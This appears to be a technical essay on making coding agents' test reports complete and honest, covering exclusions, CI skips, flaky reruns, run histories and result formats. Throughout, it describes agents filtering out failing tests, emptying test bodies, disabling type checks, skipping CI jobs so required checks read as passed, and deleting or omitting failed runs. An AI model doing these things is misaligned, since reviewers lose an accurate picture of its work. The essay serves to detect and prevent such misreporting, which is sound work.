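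> 379 of 420 tests pass. I newly excluded 31 tests. I marked C, which still fails, as an expected failure, and I filtered out all 30 integration tests. Before my change, one of those 30, D, was failing and 25 were passing. The remaining 10 of the 420 tests were already skipped or marked as expected failures.

### Long lists of old skips

A complete list works well for 41 tests but badly for a large project. Suppose a suite has 5,000 tests, of which 600 are skipped for good reasons, and an agent skips one more to hide a failure. The count rises to 601, or stays at 600 if the agent also removes an outdated skip. Even if the agent lists every skipped test, few reviewers will notice the new one.

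The remedy is to compare the list of excluded tests from the base commit with the list from the final code. Each list should include every excluded test's status and the reason for it. Tests that appear only on the second list are new exclusions, and so are tests whose status or reason has changed. In the running example, 14 tests were skipped or marked in run 1 and 41 had no pass in run 3. Comparing names alone gives 27 new exclusions, and the four integration tests that went from skipped to deselected bring the total to 31.

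An agent should then list new exclusions by name and group the old ones by reason, for example "600 standing skips: 410 Windows only, 150 need a graphics card, 40 known bugs". There are usually few new exclusions, and the reviewer needs to make a decision about them. Someone has presumably already accepted the old ones.

When the agent excludes a large group at once, 30 names in a message may be too many. It can name the group instead if the rule for membership is exact, and attach the full list. But any test in the group that was already failing should still appear by name. Otherwise readers would see only "30 integration tests" and could assume that D was left out just to save time. The 8,600-session analysis applied a similar standard to caveats in general, counting a caveat only for the specific gap it named.

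The summary should also list two kinds of older exclusion by name. The first is a standing skip that covers code the agent has just changed, because the reviewer should know that the most relevant test didn't run. The second is a test with an old expected-failure mark that now passes, because the agent may have fixed a bug by accident or broken the test.

### A missing database

When integration tests are skipped because the agent's sandbox has no database, the skip comes from a condition that a maintainer wrote long ago. Neither the agent nor the maintainer chose to exclude the tests from this run.

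Calling this a standing skip is accurate but can mislead, since the same tests may run every day on the maintainers' machines. The entry should therefore include what the tests need and where it might be available. With an entry like "26 tests skipped: no PostgreSQL in this sandbox; CI has it, no result yet", the reviewer knows to wait for CI.

The agent also has to test the base commit and its own version in the same environment. If it compares its own run with a CI run from last week, all 26 skips look new and the agent seems to have caused them. Running both versions in its sandbox correctly shows that the skips are old.

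An agent can also trigger such a condition itself, for instance by stopping the database or removing a library from the project's requirements. A search for new skip markers will miss this because the skip condition in the test file is unchanged. Comparing each test's result before and after the agent's change reveals the problem, because 25 tests that passed in run 1 would now be skipped.

### A CI job that never ran

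A CI service can also skip a whole group of tests. Suppose the project runs its integration tests as a separate job on GitHub, and the agent's pull request adds a condition so that the job runs only on the main branch. GitHub will then skip the job on the pull request. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job "will report its status as 'Success'" and won't block the merge, even if the project requires that check.

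GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that the effect of a skipped job depends on how it was skipped. If a filter on file paths or branches, or an instruction in the commit message, skips the whole workflow (the file that defines a set of jobs), its checks stay "Pending", and a required one blocks the merge. If a condition skips a single job inside the workflow, the job reports success. So if an agent leaves out 30 tests by adding a path filter to the workflow, a required check will block the merge, but if it leaves out the same tests by adding a condition to the job, the check will appear to have passed.

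A failed job can also have this effect, because GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, and those skipped jobs may not block the merge. So a project that requires only its last job, assuming that it can't succeed unless the earlier ones did, could merge a change whose build failed. GitHub suggests making the required job run regardless of how the earlier ones ended.

CircleCI, by contrast, announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would stop reporting skipped jobs to GitHub, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it. It had previously planned to report them as successes.

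If a job is skipped, its test runner never starts, so a test list built from the runner's output won't include that job's tests. The work report should list the job as a group of tests with no result and give the condition that caused the skip.

### Tests that pass without checking anything

Instead of filtering out D, the agent could have deleted the contents of D or put a `return` on its first line. The runner would find D, run it and report a pass. The total would still be 420, no list of exclusions would include D, and `--runxfail` would make no difference. Only the diff, the line-by-line record of what the agent changed, would show the edit.

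A test that should be reported as skipped is sometimes reported as passed because of an honest mistake. For example, a developer may write "if there is no database, return" where the test should have called `pytest.skip()`, and the test then passes on every machine without a database.

A report can partly cover this with one more line that lists the existing tests the agent edited and any checks it removed from them. Many such edits are legitimate, because tests can be wrong. The 8,600-session analysis judged edits by whether the test can still distinguish good code from bad. Adding a field that was missing from the test's sample data is a repair, but deleting the assertion that failed (the line that compares the actual result with the expected one) is not. A reviewer has to read the diff to apply that standard, but the list shows which tests to check.

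One agent in the same sessions turned off type checking, an automatic check for mismatched kinds of data. It wrote a loop that added an instruction to do this at the top of the TypeScript files in two directories. In its reasoning, it had considered fixing the errors in the test files instead, but chose the quicker option. The tests could all run and pass, so a report limited to test statuses would not show this change.

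### How often agents add skips

In the best direct count, coding agents never added a skip marker. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a one-page file of rules changes how agents behave. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked through small web applications, with three tasks in a row on each. The agents edited test files in 445 of these 504 steps, which is unremarkable because the tasks asked for new tests.

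Dhuri's automated screen also looked for assertions removed from existing test files, and it flagged 45 steps in which agents had removed a total of 101 lines of assertions. Some removals may have been proper, since the tasks changed what the applications did. Dhuri also found no case where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. But a search for skip markers alone would have found nothing in any of the 45 steps, so a reviewer worried about weakened tests should also check for removed assertions.

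If something never happens in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the plausible upper limit on its rate at 3/*n*. For zero out of 504 steps, that limit is about 0.6%. But the steps weren't independent, because each group of three built on the same code. Counting the 168 groups instead raises the limit to about 1.8%.

The agents also had little reason to skip tests. The applications were tiny, with at most 123 lines in the main file, and without the rules file the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests at the final step. An agent is more likely to skip an old test when the test fails and it can't find out why, which probably didn't happen often here. The screen covered only changes to files, so it would have missed a filter typed into a command.

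The 8,600-session analysis covers messier work and found agents disabling tests, but it doesn't give a clear rate for that either. Its 1.9% figure for severe weakening of checks also includes agents that bypassed required reviews or switched off branch protection, so the rate of severe cases involving tests is probably much lower. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. But the figure leaves out milder cases, probably including the agent in the running example. A better way to measure this would be to give agents a test suite with a few failures they can't fix and record every filter and marker they add.

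## Keeping the record of failed runs before a passing one

Test E failed just before it passed in run 3 on the same code. Neither a full-suite count nor a list of exclusions would show that failure, because E is now one of the 379. To see it, a reader needs a run history, which is an ordered record of every test command, the code version it ran on and its result.

### Four kinds of rerun

What a passing rerun means depends on what changed since the run before it.

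| What changed | Example | What a pass after a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The product code (the program itself) | The agent fixes the code behind A | The fix probably worked |
| The test | The agent marks C as an expected failure | The standard changed, and the program may not have |
| The selection or environment | The agent filters out D, or starts a database | The failing test didn't run, or the machine was at fault |
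| Nothing | The agent repeats the command and E passes | The result varies from run to run |

The first kind is ordinary debugging. An agent may break a function, see 40 tests fail and then fix the function. Those failures came from code that no longer exists, so a reviewer loses nothing if the summary leaves them out. In the other three kinds, the code that failed is still under review. The rerun may be legitimate, as when the agent corrects a test that expected the wrong total, but the reviewer has to know about the correction to judge it.

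A rerun can be of several kinds at once. Between runs 1 and 2, the agent changed the product code, marked C and filtered out 30 tests. A single label for run 2 would be misleading, so the history needs a separate explanation for each test whose result changed.

Establishing that nothing changed between attempts is also harder than it looks. *Retries*, the documentation of the browser-testing tool Playwright, shows how a test can detect that it is on a second attempt and clear some saved data first, which makes the second attempt a slightly different test. In CI, according to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*, rerunning all jobs takes any shared workflow file from the reference the project specified. If that reference is a branch, the file may have changed since the first attempt, even though the project's commit is the same. Rerunning only the failed jobs keeps the original version.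 An agent should therefore write "no change to code, tests or command" and make no claim about the environment unless it has checked.

Repeating a failed run without changes is acceptable in itself. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected about 4.9 million CI builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. They excluded reruns that merely followed a maintainer's approval of a build, which left 52,610 rerun builds. In 35,634 (67.73%) of these, at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. Developers reran only about 1% of all builds, presumably the ones they already suspected were unreliable, so this percentage doesn't apply to builds in general, but it shows that their suspicions were often right. The agent that reran E did what many experienced developers would have done, but it should have included the first result in its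 report.

### How repeated attempts produce a pass

Suppose an agent's edit introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail 60% of the time. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so the chance of at least one pass is 78.4%. For a failure rate *f* and *n* attempts, that chance is 1 − *f*ⁿ. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same formula, written in terms of the pass rate, to calculate how many reruns a failing flaky test needs before it passes.

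| Failure rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 22 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 78.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 90.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is plausible. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on Django that reran one test suite 22 times, and a single test 18 times, without changing the code again. It made no progress and ran out of steps. If its test had failed only 90% of the time, the agent would probably have seen it pass at least once.

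An agent that stops at the first passing run and reports only that run has selected the best of *n* results, even if it didn't intend to. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes this point about automated pipelines that retry a check until it passes and don't record the attempts. Over time, these pipelines accumulate changes that passed by luck.

The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and they may not be. A first attempt can leave a row in a database that makes the second one pass or fail. Until August 2026, pytest-rerunfailures, a popular retry plugin for pytest, reused the failed attempt's test object, so data stored on it leaked into the retry, according to the plugin's *Changelog* (2026).

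### Telling an old flaky test from a new bug

If a test fails once after an agent's edit and then passes on a rerun, either it was already flaky or the edit introduced an intermittent bug. The reviewer would probably merge the edit in the first case but not in the second. To find out which it is, the agent can run the test many times on both the base commit and the new code, in the same environment.

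Take a test F that passed in run 1 and became unreliable after the edit, and suppose it passes 20 times out of 20 on the base commit. If its true failure rate there were *f*, the chance of 20 clean runs would be (1 − *f*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is 13.9%. So the agent can say with 95% confidence that F used to fail less than about 14% of the time. (The 3/*n* rule of thumb gives 15%.)

The agent then runs F 20 times on the new code. If F fails 12 times, the edit is almost certainly responsible, because a test with a 14% failure rate would fail that often in fewer than three of a million such sets of runs. If F fails twice, the agent has learned very little, because a 10% failure rate that predates the edit would fit both sets of runs. Since F had no failures in 20 runs on the base commit, it must fail at least five of the 20 runs on the new code to reach the usual 5% significance level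 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

Twenty clean runs don't show that a test is reliable. A test that fails 2% of the time will pass 20 runs in a row about two times in three, and it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of catching one that fails 1% of the time. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 executions and still warned that this didn't guarantee finding every rare flaky test. A job that fails on every rerun can also be flaky. Ge and Zhang reran failed CI jobs up to ten times, inspected 50 that had failed every time, and found that four were flaky.

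E is an easier case than F because it failed in run 1, before the agent had edited anything, so some problem with E predates the change. But we can't tell from one failure whether E always failed on the old code and the agent partly fixed it, or whether it was flaky all along. Running E 20 times on the base commit would usually distinguish these cases, and this is normally quick even if the full suite takes hours.

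This comparison isn't available for a test that the agent has just written, because the test has no history. Such tests may also be flaky more often. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that static analysis, which examines code without running it, flagged agent-written tests as potentially flaky at an average rate of 0.435, against 0.301 for tests written by people. The difference came mostly from random values and file access. The flagged tests are only candidates, so the rate of tests that actually flake will be lower.

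A test with a long record of flakiness can still fail because of a real fault. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined CI results for Chromium. In 81.7% of the builds where tests revealed a real fault, at least one of those tests had been flaky in an earlier build. Existing methods for detecting flaky tests misclassified 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults. It is useful to report that E is a known flaky test, but an agent shouldn't present that as the reason E failed this time.

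### How Maven Surefire records retries

Some test tools can retry failed tests themselves, and they generally leave a better record than an agent that reruns the command. Surefire, the plugin that runs tests for the Java build tool Maven, is a useful example to study in detail because its record format and its bugs are public.

Apache Maven's *Rerun Failing Tests* describes a setting called `rerunFailingTestsCount`. With a value of 2, Surefire gives each failing test up to two more attempts and stops at the first pass. If any attempt passes, Surefire counts the test as flaky and the build succeeds. The console lists every attempt, and the summary line gains a total:

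`Tests run: 2, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0, Flakes: 1`

If the project in the running example used Java and the agent had switched this on for run 2, E's failure would have appeared as "Flakes: 1" in the same output as the passes.

Retrying individual tests also lets a build pass more easily than rerunning the whole suite. If ten tests each fail 5% of the time, all ten pass together in about 60% of runs. With two retries per test, the build succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A green build is therefore weaker evidence with this setting than without it, and a reader needs the flake total to judge how much weaker.

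Surefire also writes an XML file, which other programs can read, with a `testcase` entry for each test. If a test fails and then passes, its entry contains a `flakyFailure` or `flakyError` record for each failed attempt. If it fails every time, the entry contains an ordinary `failure` or `error` for the first attempt and a `rerunFailure` or `rerunError` for each later one. The records include the error message and the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the error), so a developer can check whether E failed in the same way each time, which is often the quickest clue to the cause.

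For a flaky test, Surefire records only the running time of the successful attempt in the file, so if E hangs for a minute and then passes in a tenth of a second, the file shows a tenth of a second. Apache Maven's definition of the format also has no dedicated field for the code version or the command.

In the original proposal, *New option rerunFailingTestsCount*, Luo chose these record names so that older programs could still read the files. Those programs ignore the flaky records and treat the test as passing. This was sensible for compatibility, but an old dashboard will show E as an ordinary pass.

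Because the build succeeds, developers can also ignore the flakes indefinitely. Oehme complained in *Add failOnFlakeCount option* that "there is no pressure to fix the flakes" and proposed a setting that fails the build when there are too many. Surefire has had this setting since version 3.0.0-M6. It also helps agents that check only the exit code, because the command now returns a failure code when too many tests pass only after a rerun.

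### History lost between the raw file and the report

Surefire's bug reports show that flaky tests can be recorded correctly in one file and missing from another. Carmo, in *Identify flaky tests in Surefire report*, pointed out that the XML file held the flaky records but the HTML report, which people read, did not show them. In another ticket on Apache Maven's tracker, a developer had set a limit on flakes for Failsafe, the sister plugin for integration tests. The console and the individual result files showed two flaky tests, but the summary file that Failsafe used to decide the outcome had no field for flakes, and the build succeeded.

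Other bugs make the total number of tests wrong. In one ticket on Apache Maven's tracker, a developer ran a single test that always failed, with five retries allowed. The XML file's header listed six tests and six failures, although the file contained one test entry and the console correctly reported one test. The total can also be too low. In another ticket on the same tracker, from the messaging project Strimzi, a class of seven tests had two errors, a retry of two tests had one, and a retry of the last test passed. The overall result was "Tests run: 1, Failures: 0, Errors: 0". An agent that copied that line exactly into its report would leave out six tests.

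The most serious bugs made Surefire report real failures as flakes. A JUnit test template runs one test in several contexts, much like a parametrised test. Hugo G's *JUnit5's TestTemplate failures treated as flakes with retries* describes a template that passed in one context and consistently failed in another. With retries on, Surefire summarised the two as a single flaky test. Jones's *rerunFailingTestsCount option marks some spock tests as false positive* describes a test that could never pass, because it checked whether 1 equals 2 and whether 1 equals 3. With one retry allowed, Surefire counted it as a flake and printed "BUILD SUCCESS".

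Anu describes the opposite problem in *Surefire report shows flaky tests as failures*. The log had 10,455 tests, no failures and 10 flakes, but the report showed the flakes as failures. This is annoying but much safer, because somebody will investigate.

Even a correct file can get lost in the next program along. When Surefire began adding a flake total to the header of its XML files, a Jenkins plugin that reads test results rejected the unfamiliar field. Kral, in *xUnit*, found that the plugin then skipped all the reports without failing. (Jenkins is a widely used CI server.)

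The change log in SUSE's *Package Release Info* (2026) lists fixes for several of these bugs. Version 3.5.2 has fixes for the test templates and the lost Failsafe total, and 3.5.3 has one for flakes shown as failures. But many projects use old versions, and an agent rarely has reason to check which one it is running. A work report should therefore link to the individual attempts as well as give the totals, and whoever computes the totals should count the test entries instead of relying on the header.

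### Playwright, pytest and GitHub

Playwright's summary is clearer. It labels a test "passed" if it passed the first time, "flaky" if it failed and then passed on a retry, and "failed" if every attempt failed. Its sample run of three tests ends with "1 flaky" and "2 passed". Under this convention, E is not counted as passed, and a copied total of 378 would at least not overstate the result.

The pytest plugin pytest-rerunfailures counts E as passed and adds "1 rerun" to the summary line. A command-line option makes it list the retried tests too. Since September 2026, that list has included each attempt and the final outcome. Another option, added in 2024, makes the run fail if a test passed only on a retry.

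GitHub keeps a history too, but a reviewer has to look for it. Someone with write access can rerun a workflow up to 50 times within 30 days, always on the original commit. According to GitHub's instructions, a reviewer can see an earlier attempt by opening the run and selecting that attempt from a menu labelled "Latest". A reviewer who looks only at the green check mark can't tell whether the workflow passed on the first attempt or a later one.

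None of these tools would have recorded what happened to E, because the agent ran a new command on its own machine. A Jenkins plugin comes closer to what is needed. It groups results by test and code version, and counts a test as a flake if it has both passed and failed on the same version, whichever result came last.

### A minimal run history

A useful history needs six fields for each run. For the running example, with invented version numbers, it would be:

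| Run | Code version | Command | Selection | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `4be1` (base commit) | `pytest` | 420 of 420 | 401 passed, 5 failed (A, B, C, D, E), 12 skipped, 2 expected failures | First run |
| 2 | `9c07` | `pytest -m "not integration"` | 390 of 420 | 378 passed, 1 failed (E), 8 skipped, 3 expected failures | Code: fixed A and B. Test: marked C. Selection: left out 30 tests, including D |
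| 3 | `9c07` | `pytest -m "not integration"` | 390 of 420 | 379 passed, 0 failed, 8 skipped, 3 expected failures | Nothing |

The code version field needs the most care. Agents often edit files for an hour without committing, so two runs on the same commit may have tested different code. The field should identify the exact files, for example with the commit plus a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of all uncommitted changes, including new files. If two rows have the same value in this field, neither the code nor the tests changed between those runs.

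The record of each run should include both the command and the tests it selected, because a project's settings file can add filters, and the same command may then select different tests on different days. The result should name the tests that failed, since a count of one failure doesn't show whether it is the old failure or a new one.

"What changed" should come from comparing the two versions, not from the agent's memory of what it did. For the same reason, software that logs every command can fill in this table more reliably than the agent, which can leave a run out of the table as easily as out of a written summary.

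Some runs produce no usable result, for instance because the machine ran out of memory or tested an outdated copy of the code. Jarmak recommends recording these as "indeterminate" and repeating the check. Calling such a run a failure would blame the code for a problem with the machine. Each repeat should have its own entry, so that the record shows how many attempts it took to pass.

### Stale results

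Run 3 has no result for the 30 integration tests, so an agent or a reader might look back to run 1, where 25 of them passed. Those 25 results are stale because the agent changed the code afterwards. Jarmak, like Gao, doesn't count a pass on one version as a pass on another, however small the difference.

If the agent ignored this rule, it could add the 25 old passes to the 379 new ones and report that 404 of 420 tests have passed. Each of those tests passed at some point, but no version of the code passed as many as 404 tests in any of the three runs.

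Old failures also go out of date. D failed in run 1, and the repairs to A and B may have fixed it by accident. The accurate entry is "failed on the base commit, not run since", which doesn't claim that D still fails or that it now passes.

A small edit at the end of a session can make the test results out of date. If the agent renames a variable after run 3 and then submits, all 379 passes belong to a version that won't be merged. The rename is probably harmless, but a missed occurrence would break the program. A reader can detect the late edit by comparing the code version in the last row with the version in the pull request.

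The rule can seem pedantic when only a comment or a help page has changed. The agent can then write "only `README.md` has changed since run 3" and let the reviewer decide whether the old result is good enough.

### Which runs belong in the summary

An agent may run tests dozens of times in a long session, and few reviewers will read a table with 60 rows. Many of those runs are of no interest to anyone else. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* found agents rerunning tests with a different output filter because they had cut off the output they needed.

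The full history should still exist, as an attachment. The summary then needs only the failures that no change to the product code explains. In the running example, A and B drop out because the agent fixed them. C and D still matter, but the list of exclusions already covers them. That leaves E:

> E failed in runs 1 and 2 and passed in run 3, with no change to code, tests or command between runs 2 and 3. I don't know the cause. Run 1 used the original code, so E was already failing before my change. I've attached the full history of all 3 runs.

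Even in the attachment, one line can cover repeated runs, for example "runs 7–28: same code and command, failed every time". If one of those 22 runs passed, the line has to give the number of passes and the number of failures, and the test belongs in the summary.

The rule depends on what counts as an explanation. An agent could change a comment between E's failure and its pass, and the history would show a code change. More often, the agent makes an honest mistake. It adds a short delay to the code, sees E pass once and concludes that the problem is fixed. If E fails 60% of the time, the chance of one pass without a fix is 40%, and the chance of four in a row is 2.6%. So when a test has been unreliable, the summary should name the supposed fix and give the number of clean runs since. The agent can also undo the fix and see whether the failures come back.

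Failures outside the tests need an exception, or they would fill the summary. Of the flaky failures that Ge and Zhang classified, 15.8% came from network problems and 64.99% from flaky tests. If a package server times out before any test starts, and the tests later run in full on the same code, the failed run needs to appear only in the attachment. But a timeout inside a test should stay in the summary, since the program itself may be slow.

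## Attaching machine-generated reports instead of prose claims

An agent that states a denominator, lists its exclusions and keeps a run history is still typing all of this itself. It could instead attach a results file that the test runner wrote. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An agent's summary is an account of its own work.
2. The runner's file contains facts that the summary leaves out.
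3. The runner produces the file independently of the agent.
4. A reader can tell that the file belongs to the submitted code.

If all four hold, a reviewer should believe the file over the summary.

Agents describe their own changes, but developers have always done so too. The added worry with agents is that training can reward reassuring text. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's working environment. It learned to add assurances of success to the tool outputs it predicted, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

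The agent should still explain in prose why it filtered out D and whether the user agreed to it, because a results file can't show either. The file can supply the names, counts and results.

### Run 3 as a JUnit XML file

The usual format for exchanging test results is JUnit XML, which many test runners write and many CI services read. It became popular through JUnit, a test framework for Java. There is no official specification, and Testmo's *Common JUnit XML Format & Examples* documents what tools commonly do. If the command includes the option `--junitxml`, pytest writes such a file. For run 3 it would look like this, with invented names and most entries left out:

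```xml
<testsuite name="pytest" errors="0" failures="0" skipped="11" tests="390"
    time="41.207" timestamp="2026-11-30T14:02:11+00:00" hostname="sandbox-7">
  <testcase classname="tests.test_tax" name="test_c" time="0.004">
    <skipped type="pytest.xfail" message="not fixed yet" />
  </testcase>
  <testcase classname="tests.test_paths" name="test_windows" time="0.001">
    <skipped type="pytest.skip" message="needs Windows">...</skipped>
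  </testcase>
  <testcase classname="tests.test_sync" name="test_e" time="0.310" />
</testsuite>
```

This is better than "All tests pass (379 passed)" because it lists C by name with a reason. But the file puts C under `skipped`, which Testmo defines as a test that was not executed, even though C ran and failed. Only the type, `pytest.xfail`, distinguishes C from a real skip, so a dashboard that ignores the type will show 11 skipped tests and no expected failures.

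D and the other 29 integration tests have no entries in the file. The pytest code that writes it has no field for deselected tests, so the file also omits the count of 30 that appeared in the terminal output. An agent that copies the last line of the terminal therefore tells the reader how many tests were deselected, which the attached file would not show.

A reader who also has the file from run 1 can recover most of what is missing. That file would show 420 tests, 5 failures and 14 skips. Comparing names reveals the 30 missing tests and C's new status. Comparing the totals alone is misleading, because skips fell from 14 to 11 even though the agent added an expected failure. (Four skipped integration tests dropped out of the file.)

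pytest's report file counts and lists an unexpected pass as an ordinary pass. pytest's developers check the code that writes the file with five tests: one passes, one fails, one is skipped, one fails as expected and one passes unexpectedly. The correct header for this sample is five tests, one failure and two skips. If a developer using pytest makes the expected-failure mark strict, the unexpected pass appears as a failure, with a message that begins `[XPASS(strict)]`.

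Even the total can differ from the number of entries in the file. If a test passes and then hits an error in its clean-up code, pytest counts it twice in the total, as it does in the terminal, but writes only one entry. If the test fails before the clean-up error, pytest writes two entries but adds only one to the total. Counting distinct test names gives the right number in both cases.

E's entry is empty, which means the test passed. JUnit XML treats a test as passed unless its entry contains a `skipped`, `failure` or `error` element. This makes the format fragile, because a failed test will appear to have passed if a person or program removes its `failure` element. The header's counts would then disagree with the entries, but only a reader who recounted them would notice.

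E's earlier failure is missing because run 3's file replaced run 2's, assuming the agent used the same name each time. Pytest writes the file only when a run finishes, and it overwrites any file of the same name. If the machine kills pytest halfway through a run, the old file stays in place, and a script that collects `results.xml` afterwards will pick up an earlier run's results, with only the timestamp in the header to hint at the mistake.

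### What other formats keep and lose

The Common Test Report Format (CTRF) stores results as JSON, a plain-text data format, and uses the same fields for every test tool. It gives each test one of five statuses: passed, failed, skipped, pending or other. According to docs.rs' *Enum Status*, "skipped" means that somebody chose not to run the test, "pending" means that it hasn't run yet or is waiting for some condition, and "other" covers anything else. An expected failure has no status of its own and would probably end up under "skipped" or "other", depending on who wrote the conversion program. A reader would need the optional `rawStatus` field to see the test runner's original status.

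CTRF is much better on retries. It has fields for the number of retries, the error message and result of each attempt, and whether the test is flaky. A test also counts as flaky if it passed after at least one retry. The report would show E as flaky if the runner had retried it within one run, but the agent started a new run, so the file for run 3 would show an ordinary pass.

A CTRF report can also list an earlier report as its baseline and include that report's commit. If run 3's report listed run 1's report as its baseline, a reader would know where to look for the 30 missing tests.

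CTRF's programming library lets a program override the summary counts, so a reader should recalculate them from the list of tests. When a program merges several reports, it can also keep the environment details of only the first or the last one. These details include the commit, so merging results from two versions of the code can assign all of them to one version. CTRF also has a field for AI-generated analysis of each test, so a file in this format may contain a model's prose alongside the runner's results.

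An attestation is a signed statement that ties a result to a particular code version and the system that produced it. The in-toto framework defines a common format for attestations, including a type for test results. This type contains an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave a warning or failed. For run 3, it would list 379 passing tests and perhaps C and the two older expected failures as warnings. It has no field for the 8 skipped and 30 deselected tests, although the link could lead to a fuller report.

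| | JUnit XML from pytest | CTRF | in-toto test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deselected tests | Missing | No status for them | No list |
| Skipped tests | Listed with the reason | Listed, with no dedicated field for the reason | No list |
| Expected failures | Listed as skipped, with a distinct type | Identifiable only by the optional raw status | No list |
| Unexpected passes | Same as ordinary passes | Identifiable only by the optional raw status | No list |
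| Retries | No field | Every attempt, if the tool supplies it | No field |
| Code version | Optional property | Optional field | In the signed statement around it |
| Exit code | No field | No field | No field |

Some of these gaps depend on the program that writes the file. For example, Maven Surefire adds its own rerun records to JUnit XML. Both JUnit XML and CTRF allow custom entries, so a project could add a list of deselected tests, though other tools wouldn't be set up to read it.

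A report format can't show information that the test runner didn't keep. Goldis, writing for the testing company Currents, explains that when the JavaScript runner Jest retries a test, the new result overwrites the old one, so Jest can't report flaky tests. Jest also uses "pending" for both tests that a developer deliberately skipped and tests that a filter elsewhere in the file left out. If a conversion program copied that word into CTRF, a test that the agent had filtered out would appear to be still waiting to run.

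The test runner's file contains some of the facts that the summary leaves out. In the running example, the agent omitted three things, and a JUnit XML file covering only run 3 shows just one of them, the expected failure.

### Who could have altered the evidence

A file with all the right fields is still weak evidence if the agent could have edited it. Evidence about tests can be roughly ranked by who could have changed it.

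| Evidence | Who could alter it after the run | What the agent can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The agent | Everything |
| Output pasted by the agent | The agent | Which lines appear, and their wording |
| Output captured by a tool | The agent, if it can write to the file | Which commands and results to include |
| File saved by the surrounding system | Whoever runs that system | The command, the tests and the project's settings |
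| Independent CI run | Whoever runs the CI service | The tests and settings in the pull request |
| Signed attestation | Nobody, without breaking the signature | Whatever it could influence before the signing |

The agent's mark on C survives all six because it is in the test code, and a signature will preserve the expected failure. A runner calculates its results independently, but from tests and settings that the agent may have changed.

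The signed attestation comes last because it is the hardest to alter, but a signature is only as useful as the record it covers. If the surrounding system signs the agent's prose, readers can be sure that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims about the tests are true.

Pasted output is a modest improvement on prose. The main concern is that agents often shorten a command's output so that they have less to read, which can remove the evidence before anyone pastes it. An agent could also dishonestly delete "30 deselected" from the output before pasting it.

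In the Biome case, the agent kept only the "Checked" line. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent show such a line next to its claim, since this one records only that the check finished. That would help a reader who knows Biome well, but others might take the line's last words, "No fixes applied", to mean that nothing needed fixing.

A better capture tool wouldn't have solved this, because the filter was part of the command. The same thing can happen with pytest. Suppose the agent had used this command for run 2:

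```
pytest -m "not integration" | grep -oE "[0-9]+ passed"
```

Even a full, unedited recording of the terminal would have shown only "378 passed", with no sign of E's failure or the 30 deselected tests. The exit code would normally have been 0, because it came from `grep`, which succeeds if it finds a match. The reader therefore needs the entire command, including anything after the runner's name.

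### Codex's citations of terminal output

OpenAI (2025) trained Codex, which worked in a container on OpenAI's servers, to cite terminal logs and files in its answers so that users could check what it had done.

In *System Prompt of Codex*, a third-party copy of the agent's instructions, a citation of terminal output consists of an identifier for one chunk of output, followed by a line number or range. The cited lines had to be directly relevant to the words before the citation and couldn't be blank. In tasks that ended in a pull request, Codex was to cite files when summarising code changes and terminal output when reporting tests.

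For run 3, Codex might write "All tests pass" and cite the line `379 passed, 8 skipped, 30 deselected, 3 xfailed`. A reader who followed the citation would see the skipped, deselected and xfailed counts that the sentence omits. Disclosing them would take the agent no extra work, because they are on the same line as the passed count.

Citations are less useful for E because the agent chooses which output to cite, and it would naturally choose run 3's. OpenAI described the model behind Codex as one that "iteratively runs tests until passing results are achieved". This is a reasonable way to write code, but a model that does this will usually have a passing run to cite at the end, whatever the earlier results were.

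The instructions also told Codex to put citations in its final response, not in the body of the pull request message. The person who set the task would therefore see them, but a colleague reviewing the pull request on GitHub might not.

These details date from 2025, and OpenAI may have changed them since. Yang and colleagues cite more recent OpenAI guidance that asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results. They point out that an agent can follow this guidance and still claim more than the results support.

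### Showboat

Showboat is a small command-line tool that an agent uses to build a demonstration document. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, Willison (2026) says he wrote it to let agents show their work while giving them few opportunities to cheat. The agent passes a command to Showboat, which runs it and adds both the command and its output to a Markdown file. The agent can add notes and screenshots between commands.

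According to its documentation (Showboat, 2026), Showboat adds a command's output to the document even if the command fails. It also returns the exit code to the agent, but the sample documents don't include it. The missing exit code hardly matters with pytest, whose output names the failures, but matters more with a program that fails silently.

The agent can also remove the latest entry with a command called `pop`. The documentation recommends it for errors that shouldn't stay in the document, and its example is a mistyped command. But the agent in the running example could use it like this:

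```
showboat exec demo.md bash 'pytest -m "not integration"'   # E fails
showboat pop demo.md
showboat exec demo.md bash 'pytest -m "not integration"'   # E passes
```

The finished document would contain run 3 and no trace of run 2. The agent wouldn't have broken any rule, because it would be following the tool's instructions to remove failed entries this way. If `pop` crossed entries out instead of deleting them, the document would be slightly less tidy but would still show E's failure.

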